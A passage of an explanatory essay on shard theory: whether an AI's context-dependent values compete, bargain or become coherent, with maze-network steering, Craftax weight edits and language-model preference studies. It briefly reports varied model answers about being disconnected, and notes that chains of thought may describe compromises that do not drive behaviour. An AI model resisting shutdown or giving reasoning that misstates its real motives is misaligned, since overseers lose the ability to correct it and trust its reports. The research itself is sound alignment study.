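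In the pizza case, refusing both swaps fails the test because accepting both is better by both sets of scores. The other three plans pass, and the agent can pick any of them. Each also maximises a weighted sum. Accepting both swaps is best if Lorell's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. Of the other two plans, one is best above that range and the other below it. So the agent gets the gains from the contract without having to make one, but it still behaves like a maximiser with some set of weights.

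Petersen doesn't think this amounts to having complete preferences. A mule that can't rank hay against water may walk towards the hay, and an observer can then predict where it will end up. But the mule was free to go either way, and its preferences haven't changed. Petersen also proved that if no new options appear, the rule fills none of the gaps, and that if some do appear, there is a permanent limit on how many it can fill.

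A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answered that the rule just "frontloads" the problem, because the agent commits itself at the first step. Another critic argued that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, one could build a similarly capable and often simpler agent with complete preferences. If training favours simplicity, that might matter more than any money pump.

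The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what such an agent will do in situations it has planned for, but they differ over whether choosing a plan amounts to adopting a utility function. For shards, this would matter when something unforeseen happens. A mind that has only chosen a plan can still strike a new balance between dogs and diamonds, while a mind that has adopted a utility function would keep the balance that function sets.

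### Which values survive reflection

A mind's shards may differ widely in how much they influence its final values. Soares argued, in response to Turner's diamond story, that the outcome depends heavily on how the mind resolves its internal conflicts. For example, many people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another but could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they might decide to care more about people they can't see, or less about those they can. Soares also described someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. The unease might win out even though the enjoyment is much stronger.

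Coherence doesn't settle either case. Either way of resolving the first conflict would make the person more consistent. In the second conflict, if every gain for one shard is an equal loss for the other, every policy is Pareto-efficient, so there are no gains from a deal.

Turner agreed that reflection seems sensitive in some ways, but expected a strong diamond shard to survive it, because the shard would bid against a utility function that ignores diamonds just as it bids against value drift. To last, a shard such as the pleasure in mocking rivals probably has to be active in many contexts, not just strongly in one, and also during reflection itself. It can be removed if it directly opposes other powerful shards. Turner expected conflicts over resources to be easier to settle. For example, one kind of comet might be better for making diamonds and another for making staples, so a diamond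 shard and a staple shard could divide the comets.

This reply assumes that the diamond shard is strong when the shards make their deal. Soares doubted that training would produce such a shard, since the AI might come to value glitter, or being near diamonds, instead. Turner accepted that the right shard might fail to form and considered this one of the main ways the plan could go wrong. He also didn't expect the AI to value only diamonds. According to a note added to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the 2022 post that contains the story, an AI devoted to a single quantity such as diamonds seems "extremely hard and anti-natural".

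A commenter on the exchange expected the final values to come mostly from the one or few shards most closely tied to reflective thought. A shard for doing science or seeking power would have an advantage because it would be closely connected to the planning machinery that first does the reflecting. The commenter expected most shards to be more like wanting ice cream at the sight of it than like believing that eating ice cream is morally valuable. The reflective shards would treat those shards as quirks to plan around. The mind could still end up with a coherent utility function, but most of its shards would have little or no weight in it, as they would after a takeover.

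Other people may also influence which shards a mind wants to keep. Pope said on AXRP that people learn from social feedback which motives to treat as part of who they are. So someone might keep a weak motive that others admire and disown a strong one that others don't.

Another commenter suggested treating reflection as a context like any other. If training rewards an AI for concluding that it wants more diamonds when it thinks about its values, the diamond shard should become stronger in that context too. But if the AI was rewarded for finding diamonds in mazes, the shard's influence on reflection depends on how strongly that training makes it activate when the AI is thinking about itself, without a maze present.

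## What has been observed in people and in trained networks

The negotiation hypothesis combines four claims: that one mind can hold several context-dependent goals, that these goals compete for control of its actions, that they come to make deals, and that reflection makes the mind's values more coherent. There is fairly good evidence that a single network can have several goals, and some evidence that goals compete. Studies of coherence are harder to interpret. No published experiment seems to have tested whether shards make deals.

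### Several goals in one network

The best-known experiment on shards is reported in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project Turner supervised. They studied a small network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a block of 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

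The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model predicted the network's choice correctly 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. So the network's choice of goal depends partly on the layout of the maze.

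The straight-line distance from the fork is the most interesting of these for shard theory. A good route planner would use only the number of steps, since the network can't walk through walls. If cheese attracts the network more when it merely looks close, that resembles a shard that activates at the sight of nearby cheese. But this evidence is weak, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues also compared 13 networks whose training had put the cheese in regions of different sizes. The straight-line distance had no weight in three and the opposite effect in a fourth.

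The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that works roughly like a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high numbers marked the location of the cheese. To check whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the numbers in these channels with ones from another maze. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, though some places were much harder to steer it to than others.

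Mini and colleagues could also influence the two goals separately. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go there, and doing both at once had both effects. These results count somewhat against Beren's "one-big-circuit" view, in which everything is too entangled for separate shards to exist.

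This work doesn't rule out Beren's other alternative, in which the network does all its sorting at the input end. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit may stop the network from detecting cheese while leaving any drive towards cheese intact. The researchers also identified circuits for only one of the goals, so they didn't observe a cheese circuit and a corner circuit competing.

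Even "a cheese shard and a corner shard" was too simple a description. In an earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers admitted that they had expected to find these two goals and had dismissed behaviour that didn't fit as exceptions. They had come to think the network's goals were richer. This shows how easily one can explain behaviour after the fact by naming a shard for it. Still, Turner later cited the experiment as evidence that real systems develop multiple situational shards, and that seems fair for this one small network.

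### Competition for control

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes a similar attempt with a network that plays Craftax, a game resembling a two-dimensional Minecraft. The researcher first tried to predict the network's next goal, such as which item it would gather, from its internal activity. This worked no better than predicting the goal from the network's input, so there was no sign that the network represented explicit goals.

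Changing the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the network, each to do one task, such as killing cows or making torches, and transferred only the most-changed weights back to the original. Between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights were enough to make the original as good at the new task as the retrained copy. When the researcher transferred the weights for two tasks at once, the network usually pursued both.

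The researcher compared this to "a shard activating when certain conditions apply" and suggested that retraining might have strengthened existing shards. But retraining could also have created new reflexes, in which case the result shows that goals are easy to add separately and is weaker evidence about what the original network contained. The researcher also found no evidence of long-term planning. If this network has shards, they are more like the thermostats Pope and Turner describe than the negotiators Udell describes.

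Animal brains offer a closer parallel to bidding. A commenter on Pope and Turner's essay compared it to the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet's account of lampreys, a kind of parasitic fish, in *The Hungry Brain*. In the lamprey's pallium, the structure from which the cerebral cortex evolved, different regions specialise in different behaviours, such as tracking prey or fleeing from predators. Each region sends a "bid" to the striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia. The bid is stronger when the behaviour seems more valuable at that moment, so a nearby predator leads to a strong bid for fleeing. The basal ganglia suppress all the behaviours by default and release only the one with the strongest bid.

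If Guyenet is right, some brains have context-dependent influences that compete for control of the body. The region with the strongest bid controls the muscles, and the others get nothing in return for giving way, so the competition doesn't involve bargaining. The parallel also explains little about where the bids come from, whereas in shard theory reinforcement builds them up over a lifetime.

Shard theory may fit people less well than it fits lampreys. According to a 2024 Alignment Forum post, *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, the theory's emphasis on context fits well with what psychologists know about conditioning, but it neglects top-down influences in the brain that may make learned values less tied to particular situations. Pope and Turner also report a result that goes against their own account, from pigeon research on the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with something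 because of the effort or money already put into it.

### Do people become more coherent when they reflect?

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people change choices that break rules they endorse. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. One was transitivity, which rules out preference cycles. For each rule, the subjects decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves. Any of their decisions could determine their pay.

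About 85% of subjects accepted each rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, such as one under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must choose C over A. Only about 10% accepted those. The subjects then chose between lotteries that had led people to break the rules in earlier experiments. They broke a rule 30% of the time if they had accepted it and 24% of the time if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

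Finally, the subjects saw each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it, and could change either, both or neither. In 47% of cases they changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they gave up the rule and kept their choices. So reflection often made people more coherent, but in 37% of cases they left the conflict as it was.

A shard theorist could say that an abstract question about rules activates different shards from a choice between two lotteries, and that seeing both together activates all of them. A simpler explanation, also possible, is that people made careless choices and corrected them. Nothing in the experiment required one part of a person to give up one thing in exchange for another.

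In a shorter online experiment on one of the rules, people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to revise their choices to follow the rule. One might expect the opposite if minds become more coherent as they get smarter. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat this result as only suggestive. People with high scores may have been more likely to break the rule on purpose.

Some of the coherence may also have come from the experimenters. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to limit this by using neutral wording, and subjects were much more likely to give up the reversed rules than the normal ones, which suggests that they weren't simply trying to please the experimenters. But the experimenters found the conflicts for the subjects, whereas in ordinary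 life people have to notice their own inconsistencies, and many probably never do.

### Do networks become more coherent?

Trained networks can develop fairly coherent preferences without any obvious reflection. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small networks to find objects in mazes. A dozen of them learned to pursue a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 then learned to pursue a second one. The networks never had to choose between objects during training. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze, sometimes with new colours or shapes, and recorded which one each network reached first.

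Brown and Young scored the objects separately for each network and modeled its choice between two objects as depending only on the difference in their scores. Scores based on some of the pairs correctly predicted the network's more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs. These were simple image-processing networks, and nothing in their training required goals to bargain with each other, so ordinary learning seems to be enough to produce this much coherence.

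Brown and Young predicted the networks' preferences quite well from their training alone, using a model in which an object's value is roughly the sum of the values of its colour and shape. This resembles the softmax rule for combining bids, although a colour and a shape aren't necessarily separate shards.

Goals from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, and they could also hold back new ones. When a network learned to pursue a red diamond and then a red cross, it came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than if the first object hadn't been red. Presumably its attraction to red things already earned most of the reward, which left little for training to reinforce. An established value can therefore keep a new one weak even if nothing in the network predicts the new value or steers away from it.

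Language models can also have coherent preferences, at least when they answer simple questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with the options in both orders in case a model favoured the first or second answer. They looked for preference cycles like the one in Gustafsson's money pump. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did.

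This is strong evidence that these models don't just answer at random. But they had to answer "A" or "B", so a model that couldn't rank two outcomes had no way to show it. Shards also depend on context, so a model might rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire but act on quite different priorities when writing code or comforting someone. And because the models answered with a single letter, the experiment can't show that reflection made their preferences coherent. Larger models had fewer cycles, but that could result from their training.

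Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a less tidy pattern when models had to reason. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias and variance. A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and part of it is variance if the answers change between attempts. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

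Models were more incoherent on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions that led them to reason for longer or take more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but even on the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. Within one family of models, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The models in the study, such as Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, are well behind the best now available.

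Most of these results are about how consistent a model's errors are, which is different from how consistent its values are. A model with settled values may still guess at a hard physics question, and a model whose values seriously conflict may make the same choice every time because the same value always wins. The study comes closest to testing values with a set of open-ended safety questions, where the models' answers also varied more when they reasoned for longer. In one example about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

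The results of Hägele and colleagues suggest that neither more reasoning nor a larger model can be relied on to remove such conflicts. If written reasoning reliably settled them, one might expect longer reasoning to lead to more consistent answers. But the results don't show that reflection makes conflicts worse, because models may write more when they are already unsure, and allowing models more reasoning made most of them slightly more coherent.

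### What would count as evidence of a deal

Suppose an AI used to give up three diamonds for a dog in some contexts and three dogs for a diamond in others, and now trades them one for one everywhere. Its shards may have made a deal, or training may have rewarded equal trades. The dog shard may have taken over, so that the AI now values diamonds only because it can exchange them for dogs. Or the AI may have replaced both values with a broader one, such as an interest in beautiful things, that happens to count dogs and diamonds equally. The AI makes the same trades in all four cases, so we can't infer from its coherence which one happened.

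A better experiment would change something that matters only to bargainers. In the earlier dog and diamond example, each shard gets 3 without a deal and 4 by sharing. If the dog shard could get 4.5 without a deal, it should stop accepting an equal split and hold out for better terms. A habit of sharing that came from training would probably continue until further training changed it. Researchers could freeze the network's weights during the experiment to rule out new training as the cause of any change. They would also have to check that the diamond shard still did better than it would without a deal, since otherwise the dog shard might have become strong enough to get its way.

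The maze network is probably too simple for such an experiment. Language models are more promising because many of them write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The LessWrong discussion that reopened the subject of shard theory started from the idea that these chains of thought give researchers a better, though imperfect, view of how models reason. One participant thought that shard theory described current language models fairly well, but that smarter ones might end up maximising whichever goals won a complex competition. Such a competition could end in a takeover by some shards as easily as in a bargain between them.

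To negotiate in a chain of thought, rather than just list pros and cons, a model would need to work out what each of its values would lose without an agreement, find a plan that was better for all of them, and follow it later when only one of those values was active. Even then, the text might be misleading. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people weighing options and reaching compromises, so a model could write about a compromise that had no effect on what it did.

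Researchers could test this by removing the agreement from the chain of thought, or changing its terms, and seeing whether the model acts differently. They could also check whether the agreement carries over to a new conversation. Unless the model can read its earlier notes, it has no record of the agreement and would have to reach it again. If it can read them, the notes might help the agreement last as Ainslie's personal rules do, by making each lapse count as evidence about what the model will do next time. But if the shards compete mainly in the calculations that produce each word, most of their conflicts would never appear in the text.
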